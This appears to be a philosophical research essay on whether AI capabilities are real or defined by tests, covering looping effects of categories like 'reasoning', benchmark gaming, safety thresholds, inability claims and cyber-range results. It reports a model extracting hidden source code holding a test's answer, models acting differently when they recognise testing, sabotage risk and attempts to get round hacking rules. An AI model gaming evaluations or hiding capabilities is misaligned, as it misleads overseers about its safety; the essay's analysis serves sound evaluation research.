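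This view is closer to instrumentalism than Dennett's, and only part of it applies to capabilities. Van Dijk relies on the claim that nobody can observe another's mental states from outside. But researchers can check whether a model can add without access to its experience. They can also look for the mechanism and change it, so their evidence isn't limited to whether ascribing the capability is useful. The point about different communities applies better, since a buyer may be content with a prediction when a researcher wants an explanation.

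Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of Othello moves, and probes could then read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act. Interpretationists such as Dennett tie beliefs and desires to the best explanation of behavior, so on their view a model's outputs would have to be stable enough to be best explained as pursuing goals. The evidence for this comes mostly from games and is suggestive but not decisive.

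Capabilities don't seem to require desires. A pocket calculator can add without wanting anything, so a model could be capable of arithmetic without wanting anything either. But on Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model that is capable of a task would reliably succeed at it if it tried, and this needs an account of what trying is for a system that may not have goals. The Othello result is evidence for a narrow capability, keeping track of a board, but it is little evidence about whether "reasoning" describes one pattern or several.

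In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt use related ideas to argue that language models can be good scientific models of human language. They think language models capture some of its "modal structure", meaning roughly what would happen under various conditions, even if they don't reveal its mechanisms. Kepler's laws similarly describe the orbits of planets but not the forces that produce them. They don't think successful prediction guarantees that a model has captured modal structure. The best Earth-centered models of the heavens were accurate to several significant figures, although the planets don't move in the combinations of circles those models used. Realists take persistent success as a sign that a model has captured modal structure, and successful intervention as a sign that it has captured causes.

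Their argument treats an AI system as a scientific model of language, whereas here a statistical model describes AI systems. The argument still works. BenchPress could be right about which scores would go together even if its factors, like the old astronomers' circles, correspond to nothing inside the models. But unlike planetary orbits, which don't depend on what astronomers publish, the correlations between benchmarks depend partly on what developers decide to train, so the two-factor description could stop working even if the original calculation was correct.

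## How capability categories change the models they describe

Companies use words like "reasoning" and "coding" to decide what to build, so AI models might be quite different if nobody had talked about these categories, whereas planets would follow the same orbits if astronomers had never classified them. If scores on different reasoning benchmarks are correlated, this may be because of how models work, or because of what companies have been trying to make since they adopted the word "reasoning".

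### Natural kinds and groupings for a purpose

Philosophers call a grouping a *natural kind* if it reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an example. "Culinary vegetables" is not a natural kind, though cooks have good reasons to group carrots with tomatoes. Zinc also passes Kim's test for a proper kind because findings about one sample carry over to others, whereas a botanist who studies carrots learns little about tomatoes.

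Capabilities rarely have boundaries as sharp as those of a chemical element, so the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of kinds suits them better. For Boyd, a kind can be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins usually have red breasts and a characteristic song, but one that can't sing is still a robin. The properties recur because robins inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. Some philosophers drop the mechanism and require only that the cluster be stable, a view an instrumentalist could accept.

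For "reasoning" in AI, the cluster might include solving competition mathematics, answering hard science questions, finding errors in programs, and doing better when allowed to write out the steps. Architecture is one possible mechanism. Krakauer suggests that the general factor is closer to a real mechanism if the transformer design or the training objective makes scores correlate than if shared training text does. But nearly all language models are transformers, including those that reason badly, so architecture alone can't explain why some models have most of the cluster and others have little of it. Training text varies more, and a collection rich in textbooks and code could supply several of these abilities at once. Developers also make different training choices. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can include both mathematics and code, and may also make the model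 write longer solutions.

Boyd's account allows all of these mechanisms, but they support different inferences. If mathematics and coding are linked because of how transformers learn, the link should also hold for future transformers. In Burnham's "contingent" world, where developers improve each ability separately, the link lasts only as long as they keep working on both.

For now, "coding" and "agentic ability" look even more like groupings made for a purpose, rather than natural kinds. "Coding" covers any work that produces a program, from adjusting a web page to designing a database. "Agentic ability", meaning success at long tasks that require tools, depends partly on the software around the model. In the two analyses of benchmark scores, by Burnham and by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, some agent tasks fell at opposite ends of the second factor.

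### Looping effects

*Making Up People*, an essay by the philosopher Ian Hacking in the London Review of Books, describes how classifying people can change them, so that the classification has to change too. Hacking calls this the *looping effect*. For example, around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. At first, a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. The larger number became part of the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more personalities. Hacking calls people classified in this way "moving targets" because studying them changes them.

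Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, sets out Hacking's distinction between interactive and indifferent kinds. People create or significantly change an interactive kind by forming a concept of it and acting on that concept. Indifferent kinds are not affected in this way, so calling a particle a lepton, for example, does nothing to the particle. Hacking thought only kinds of people were interactive.

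Critics replied that many other things change when people classify them. James Bogen pointed out that classifying marijuana as an illegal drug changes how people grow it, which changes the plants. Mary Douglas gave the example of microbes, which mutate in response to our attempts to kill them. Hacking had said of the tuberculosis vaccine that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words", and he answered that microbes aren't aware of what we do to them.

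Khalidi finds these answers inadequate. Words alone rarely change people either, since someone has to treat patients according to the diagnosis. Awareness speeds up the loop because people can respond within a lifetime, but the loop can run without it. For example, humans picked out the tamer wolves and bred them, over many generations producing dogs, which then needed new labels such as "golden retriever". Tsou (2025) also considers looping a problematic criterion for separating the human and natural sciences.

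The critics seem to be right, and AI models are another example. The models are more like dogs than like Hacking's patients, because developers act on the category and the models don't need to understand it. Kennel clubs publish a standard for each breed, and breeders choose parents that match it, so later dogs may fit the standard better than the dogs that inspired it. Breeding takes many generations, but a company can release a new model within months.

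### From a word to a type of model

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how "reasoning" became a technical term and then a product feature. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues published a paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but wrote in the title that the method "elicits reasoning". Reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 later credited chain-of-thought with better "reasoning capabilities", meaning higher scores on standard benchmarks. Qwen3 models have a setting called "enable_thinking" that makes them write longer responses.

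LaCroix and colleagues argue that words with both an everyday and a technical meaning attract investment because the public hears the everyday one, while developers can fall back on the technical one if someone objects. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive. The prospect of investment also gives companies a reason to build models that fit these words.

Developers need a benchmark to measure progress in a capability category, and someone has to choose its tasks. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that benchmarks construct a capability through these choices rather than reveal it, and that people later treat the choices as natural. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) says that researchers tend to replace an open-ended capability with well-defined problems that have verifiable answers. Negotiating a contract takes reasoning but has no answer key, so it is less likely to appear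 in a benchmark than a competition problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* says that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

Developers can then train for the benchmark. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that benchmarks turn performance into an explicit optimization target. Krakauer notes that this feedback is absent from psychological testing, where nobody redesigns the test-takers to suit the test. Developers may neglect categories that have no benchmark. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI systems still can't keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark exists for this ability.

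The clearest measurements of this step come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the site. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for performance on other tasks.

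Companies also influenced the rankings by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena let some of them test several versions privately and release only the best score, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To show how this could help a company, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance, but a company could have published only the higher score. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the result of this experiment doesn't depend on their judgment of other companies.

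Selective reporting changes the published scores without changing any model, though it can still affect which models people use. Singh and colleagues also submitted two release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. A company that releases whichever version scores higher is using the scores to choose which model people get.

### Whether the scores then come together

The last step is that scores on the category's benchmarks rise together, which makes the category look more unified. Suppose that skills in mathematics and science are uncorrelated across models, and each has a variance of 1. Companies then start to invest in "reasoning", which raises both skills in a given model by the same amount, regardless of where they started. If that amount has a variance of v across models, the correlation between the two skills becomes

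v / (1 + v)

With v = 1 the correlation is 0.5, and with v = 3 it is 0.75. A factor analysis of more such benchmarks would find a "reasoning" factor, even though neither skill helps the other. But if every company invests equally, v is 0 and the skills remain uncorrelated, even though both scores rise from year to year. The loop makes a category look more unified only while some companies invest in it more than others.

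The evidence for this step is weak. Krakauer removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks. In what remained, the correlation between competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA) was 0.92 among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.13 among seven from the following six months. The loop predicts a rise if companies were investing unequally in reasoning. However, the first component accounted for almost all of the variance in the earlier group, so the 0.92 correlation describes a small remainder. The later group also mostly predates the release of reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about what happened once companies were competing to build them. Researchers have documented the naming, the benchmarks and the training, but the growing unity of "reasoning" is still a prediction.

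Models might also learn a category from their training text, which can include descriptions of what AI models do and answers in which other models write out their reasoning. This would be closer to Hacking's example, in which patients could learn from therapists and talk shows how someone with multiple personalities was expected to behave. There is little direct evidence that learning a category this way affects capabilities. An article saying that models can do geometry, unlike a worked solution, contains no geometry, so it seems more likely to change how a model describes itself than what it can solve. To isolate the effect of descriptions, researchers could train two models on the same text, except with discussion of AI removed for one of them, and compare how they perform.

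### Goodhart's law and a moving target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular form of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The training experiment with Chatbot Arena data illustrates this. The win rate on ArenaHard was supposed to indicate a model's general ability, but it more than doubled with little improvement elsewhere.

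Kalaitzidis distinguishes Goodhart's law from looping. Goodhart's law describes a measure that no longer tracks a stable target, whereas in a loop the target changes too. Suppose people once used "reasoning" to mean drawing sound conclusions about anything, including contracts, and gradually came to use it to mean solving checkable problems step by step. A mathematics benchmark would then be a better measure of "reasoning" than before, even if models were no better at drawing sound conclusions about contracts.

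One could distinguish a failed measure from a change in what "reasoning" means by keeping some tests that fit the old meaning, such as tests on contracts. If models improve on contracts as well as mathematics, the training has improved reasoning in the old sense. If they improve only on mathematics, but developers still cite those scores as evidence that models can handle contracts, the measure has failed in the way Goodhart described. If people no longer expect "reasoning" to cover contracts, the meaning has changed.

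Ho and colleagues found little sign of widespread failure of the first type. They estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that developers had probably optimized for and once from the rest. The estimates from the first group were only 0.12 units higher, compared with a difference of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But their method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores. If every developer had trained equally hard for a benchmark, the method would rate it as easier, and the comparison would miss the effect. The small difference therefore suggests that no group of models gained an unusual advantage, but it is weaker evidence that training for benchmarks had no effect. The comparison also can't detect a change in what people mean by "capability".

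Kalaitzidis goes further and argues that the loop creates a "structural ceiling", a limit on progress that researchers can't see because their benchmarks share the assumptions that produce it. His argument is conceptual, and he gives no measurements. Researchers do notice some of these limits. Singh and colleagues, for example, checked how Chatbot Arena data affected performance on other tasks. Training for a narrow benchmark can also produce abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, so the loop may add to models' abilities as well as narrow what people look for.

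### Whether a made category is real

Even if companies created the "reasoning" cluster by training for it, that wouldn't make the category unreal. Vitamin C made in a factory is still vitamin C, and roentgenium is a chemical element although physicists had to make it by fusing bismuth and nickel. Khalidi argues that interactive kinds depend on human thought for their existence without being merely in our minds. If every benchmark disappeared tomorrow, existing models would keep their weights and any capability that training had put in them. That is enough for the realist's claim that a capability exists apart from the tests, even if it exists because of them.

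People can make a category real by building what it names, but they can also fail to build it. Hacking compared child abuse with "satanic ritual abuse". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both categories have a social history, but investigators found real cases of the first, while a British inquiry found no evidence to support the reported cases of the second. A company can similarly name a capability, write a benchmark and publish high scores even if nothing in the model connects the tasks. Score differences can also lack a basis in the models, as when two identical copies on Chatbot Arena scored 17 points apart.

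How the category depends on people also matters. The philosopher André Kukla distinguished facts that beliefs cause from facts that consist in people's conventions. A rumor that a bank is failing, for example, can cause a real run on the bank. "Reasoning model" as a product label is closer to a convention, since a company can rename its product at will. The skills the model gained in training are like the bank run, because they remain when the name changes.

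Hacking makes a related distinction between whether anyone had multiple personalities in 1955 and whether this was then a recognized way to be a person. Likewise, "reasoning model" was not a type of product in 2021, but that doesn't settle whether earlier models could reason. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that base models can already produce many of the solutions that later training teaches them to produce reliably. A new category can therefore lead companies to build a new type of model, even if some of its abilities already existed in base models.

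Boyd's account offers a reasonable standard for deciding between the two conclusions. A made category is real to the extent that something keeps its properties together and lets us predict new cases. Correlations among models built after companies adopted the category can't show what that something is, but training a model for one ability in the cluster and measuring the others can help. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved science and coding, so at least some of the abilities in the "reasoning" cluster improve together without developers training for each one. Medicine improved much less, so companies that want models to reason well about medicine may have to train for that separately. A later correlation between medical and mathematical scores would then partly reflect that decision.

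## What the dispute means for safety thresholds and claims of inability

AI companies and lawmakers write rules that require extra safeguards for models with certain capabilities. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out, policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics benchmark. They have even more reason to care whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. But most of the evidence comes from tests, so applying the rules requires a view on what test results show about capabilities.

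### What the thresholds describe

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that set *thresholds*, or levels of capability that call for stronger precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework tied each level to required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

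The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several kinds of threshold. One covers AI systems with "the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. This ability is a property of the model, but it depends partly on the people being helped, since the same model might help a chemistry graduate a great deal and an experienced weapons scientist hardly at all. A stricter threshold covers systems that can "functionally substitute" for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For this threshold, how the system works doesn't matter, as long as the team can do without the specialist.

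The threshold for AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling its speed would mean a gain of about 81-fold in the same time. People can look for this speedup in the world without agreeing on what "research ability" is. A further threshold, for sabotage, applies to systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could push a model over that threshold by giving it more access, without changing its weights.

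OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended, real-world critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. Both criteria concern what the model can do, so a model could meet them even if it had never attacked anything. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The term refers to a property of the model but defines that property by a possible outcome.

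Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this definition is comparative, like Borsboom's example of a place in a race, so a model could lose its high impact capabilities when a competitor releases a stronger one. The law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Realists and instrumentalists would count these operations in the same way, because the total is neither a capability nor a test result.

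None of these rules defines its threshold as a benchmark score. Their wording suits realism because it describes a capability as something tests give evidence about. Instrumentalists can still read each threshold as a prediction about what would happen if someone used the model in a certain way.

### An inability claim as an argument

An *inability claim* is the claim that a model can't do a dangerous task, offered as a reason why it is safe. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

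1. The model failed a set of test tasks.
2. A model that could cause the harm would have succeeded at some of these tasks.
3. The testers did enough to bring out the model's best performance.
4. Therefore, the model can't cause the harm.

A few failed attempts don't show that a model is unable to do a task. If a model fails 12 independent attempts, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 22%. To get that limit down to 1%, they would need 299 failures in a row. Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

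Testers also have to decide what counts as failing. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting this as a failure is reasonable if the test is meant to measure ordinary programming. But if the evaluator wants to show that the model can't hack, the same behavior is a reason to doubt that claim.

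Both realists and instrumentalists can defend the premise that the tasks represent the danger. A realist can argue that the tasks and the harm depend on the same capability. An instrumentalist can point to correlations between the tasks and real incidents, if there are enough incidents. Either can argue that the task is a necessary step in causing the harm, so a model that can't do the task can't cause the harm. That argument could fail, because a model may find a route that the testers didn't think of.

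Realism matters most for the premise about how hard evaluators tried. If a capability exists apart from the tests, a model may have it and still fail them, and further training might reveal the capability instead of creating it. Realists therefore have a reason to keep trying other prompts, tools and training, but no clear point at which to stop. A strict instrumentalist thinks there is nothing hidden to find and concludes only that this model failed with these prompts, tools and budgets. That conclusion is unlikely to be wrong, but it is nearly useless to a company about to release the model to users who will try other prompts and tools. A less strict instrumentalist would estimate how much scores usually rise when people try harder, and allow for that.

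In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Realists and instrumentalists would both tell the company to run the tests again, realists because the tests might have missed a capability, and instrumentalists because they left out conditions users would certainly try.

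Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens any inference from failure.

### From inability to safeguards

Claims of inability were easier to defend in 2024, when models failed more of the dangerous tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

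Under the policy Anthropic adopted later that year, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the harm won't happen. For sabotage, the argument may at first rest mainly on the model's limitations. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add monitoring, limits on access, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people. The argument still includes tests showing that the model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, but it no longer has to depend on them alone.

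OpenAI went further with its Astra model. It concluded from preliminary results that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it built safeguards accordingly. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the model's rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk.

If a company acts on a capability that nobody can rule out, the dispute becomes less urgent, because the company doesn't have to establish that the capability exists. However, a claim about safeguards has much the same structure as an inability claim. It rests on the premises that the testers failed to get dangerous help, that their attempts were representative of real attackers' attempts, and that they tried hard enough. An attacker who needs only one good answer can keep rephrasing the request, so even a 91.5%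 refusal rate gives limited protection by itself.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol's failures had licensed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the model has to break into. For its hardest range, Zero Energy, AISI created the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The model had to recover an administrator's scrambled password from the research part of the network. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak path for the model to find.

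AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI's chief executive said that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

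Sol's failures are a good example of how little such failures can establish, although AISI published the three models' results together, so this wasn't a case of an earlier reassurance later proving wrong. The failures supported the claim that Sol, with its safeguards off and with the tools and budget AISI gave it, was unlikely to break into this network, but not the claim that it was harmless. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. A company that had inferred "no dangerous cyber capability" from Sol's results on Zero Energy would have been wrong.

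The failures also did not show that the next model would fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real systems, while Sol solved 34. The rise from Sol's 15% to Astra's 38% is large, but the change on Zero Energy was larger, from no successes to success on every attempt. As with the earlier example of a 20-step problem, a model can improve at many of the steps before it completes a single attack, so someone watching only the final result would have had no warning.

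The result also depends on the budget. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, at least half of the 12 successes would have been failures, even with the same model. AISI also noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Establishing a success rate below 1% with 299 failed runs at $168 each would cost about $50,000, and the finding would apply to only one budget and one set of tools.

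A claim that a model can't do a task can become false when the model is updated under the same name. AISI tested a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The claim "Mythos Preview can't solve Cooling Tower" would therefore have needed to specify the version.

The Astra successes also have limits. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and it lacked the cloud services that most companies use. The designers had intended the models to have to take over the outer machines before reaching the protected ones, but a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip this step by disguising their traffic as coming from inside the network. An inability claim based on that step would therefore have been wrong for this network, even if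 the models could not take over the outer machines.

Successes support stronger conclusions than failures do. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it can break into this network under these conditions, whatever one thinks capabilities are. The result closely matches OpenAI's description of attacking a hardened target when given only a goal, and AISI considers it support for the Critical rating. That rating still requires an inference from a simulated network without defenders to a real one with them. A claim of inability requires a much larger inference, from failure under a few conditions to failure under all the conditions that matter.

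### Whether "cyber capability" is one thing

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. It distinguishes two cyber skills, both of which an attacker needs: finding flaws in software (*vulnerability discovery*) and turning a known flaw into a working attack (*exploit development*).

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index to measure progress. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks test exploits and only one focuses on defense, so the index supports a claim about exploits better than one about "cyber capability".

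The best models had nearly maxed out every suitable benchmark for finding software flaws, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws 21 organizations recorded over time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the rise could come from more searching rather than a more capable model. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

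Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. This is plausible, but people had already examined curl's code unusually thoroughly, and even a much better tool would find little if few flaws remained. The evidence therefore shows a large gap in how well researchers measured discovery and exploitation. It doesn't show that the two have separate causes in the model, or that only one improved.

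Finding flaws and exploiting them are also skills that help each other. A working exploit confirms that the flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. A realist might say that discovery and exploitation draw on some of the same mechanisms, while an instrumentalist might keep separate scores for the two because they predict different things.

For safety, separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them are clearly better than a single combined score. A model that finds a usable flaw in 80% of targets and can exploit 5% of the flaws it finds will break into 4% of targets. If its exploit rate rises to 50%, it will break into 40%, ten times as many. The average of its two skill scores would rise only from 42.5% to 65%, so an evaluator watching the average would miss most of the increase in danger. OpenAI's threshold avoids this problem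 because it requires a model either to both find flaws and develop exploits, or to carry out whole attacks.

### When the claim is about "AI"

Academic papers often contain inability claims that aren't meant to be about safety. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested.

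In one invented but realistic example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with a single prompt and no tools. They conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a policy paper cites the finding after companies have released much stronger models. Each step seems reasonable to someone who has read only the previous one, but the original result concerned one model under one set of conditions.

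Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how outdated the tested models were. In the 12,668 papers they could compare, the typical model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

These figures are inexact because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, and the researchers had to estimate it for most of the others. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an index score, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the larger figure, or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models. Either way, the model tested in the typical paper was weaker than the best one available.

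A more basic problem is that papers often omit the test conditions. Only 21.2% of the full texts of papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning setting was on. For a strict instrumentalist, a score without its conditions is an incomplete claim. A realist may think the capability stays the same when the setting is off, but without knowing the conditions can't judge whether the test gave the model a fair chance to use it.

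Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the experiments with newer models, and they warn that a paper that used an old model isn't necessarily wrong, because some tasks may be just as hard for today's best models. Their results show that readers often can't tell how long a conclusion should hold. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting what the researchers tested and how. A general claim that AI can't do a task becomes false as soon as one model can do it, but a claim that names the model version, tools, budget and date can still be true of that version years later.

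### Choosing what should trigger precautions

A threshold based on outcomes, such as a doubling of the speed of AI progress, requires the least agreement about capabilities. Realists and instrumentalists can both measure the speed, although they may disagree about what caused a change. But the outcome can occur before safeguards are in place. Rules about biological weapons have to rely on predicted outcomes, because waiting until someone makes a weapon would be too late to prevent it. Companies can get some evidence for these predictions from trials in which people attempt a similar but harmless task with or without the model's help.

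Adding a safety margin to a threshold on task results can trigger precautions earlier. Suppose a company thinks a model would be dangerous once it could solve 60% of a set of tasks. Suppose also that better tools and further training have raised earlier models' scores by up to 25 percentage points after release. The company should act at 35%. Instrumentalists can accept this policy without believing in hidden capabilities, because the margin comes from past scores. Realists can accept it as protection against capabilities that the tests failed to bring out, but they will want a reason to expect the old margin to hold for a model trained in a new way.

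That worry is justified. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold scale-up of its models. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Mythos Preview also suggests that a company that had allowed for six months of unexpected progress in exploits would probably have allowed too little. A single index may forecast typical models well and still miss a sudden jump like this.

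A margin also requires a test with partial scores. Zero Energy's final goal has no partial scores, because a model either recovers the password or doesn't. On an earlier range, AISI counted how many steps of the attack each model completed for a given number of tokens, which shows progress before a model succeeds. Such a count can mislead if a model skips steps, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

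Realists have the strongest reason to want thresholds based on internal evidence, since researchers might see a mechanism before anyone finds the prompt that makes the model use it. Instrumentalists can use the same evidence whenever it improves their predictions. But researchers haven't yet identified a mechanism for any capability as broad as "cyber capability" or "research ability", so evaluators applying such a threshold would have little to check. Anthropic plans to use interpretability in its assessments of how its models tend to behave, but doesn't make it a condition of any capability threshold.

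For now, evidence from a model's internal activity should be grounds for tightening precautions but not for relaxing them. Suppose a model gives wrong answers on a test about dangerous chemistry, but researchers can recover the right answers from its internal activity and can make the model write them by changing that activity. Realists and instrumentalists would then both have reason to reject the claim that the model is unable to answer. If the researchers had found nothing, neither side would have much reason to believe the claim, because current methods could easily have missed the mechanism.
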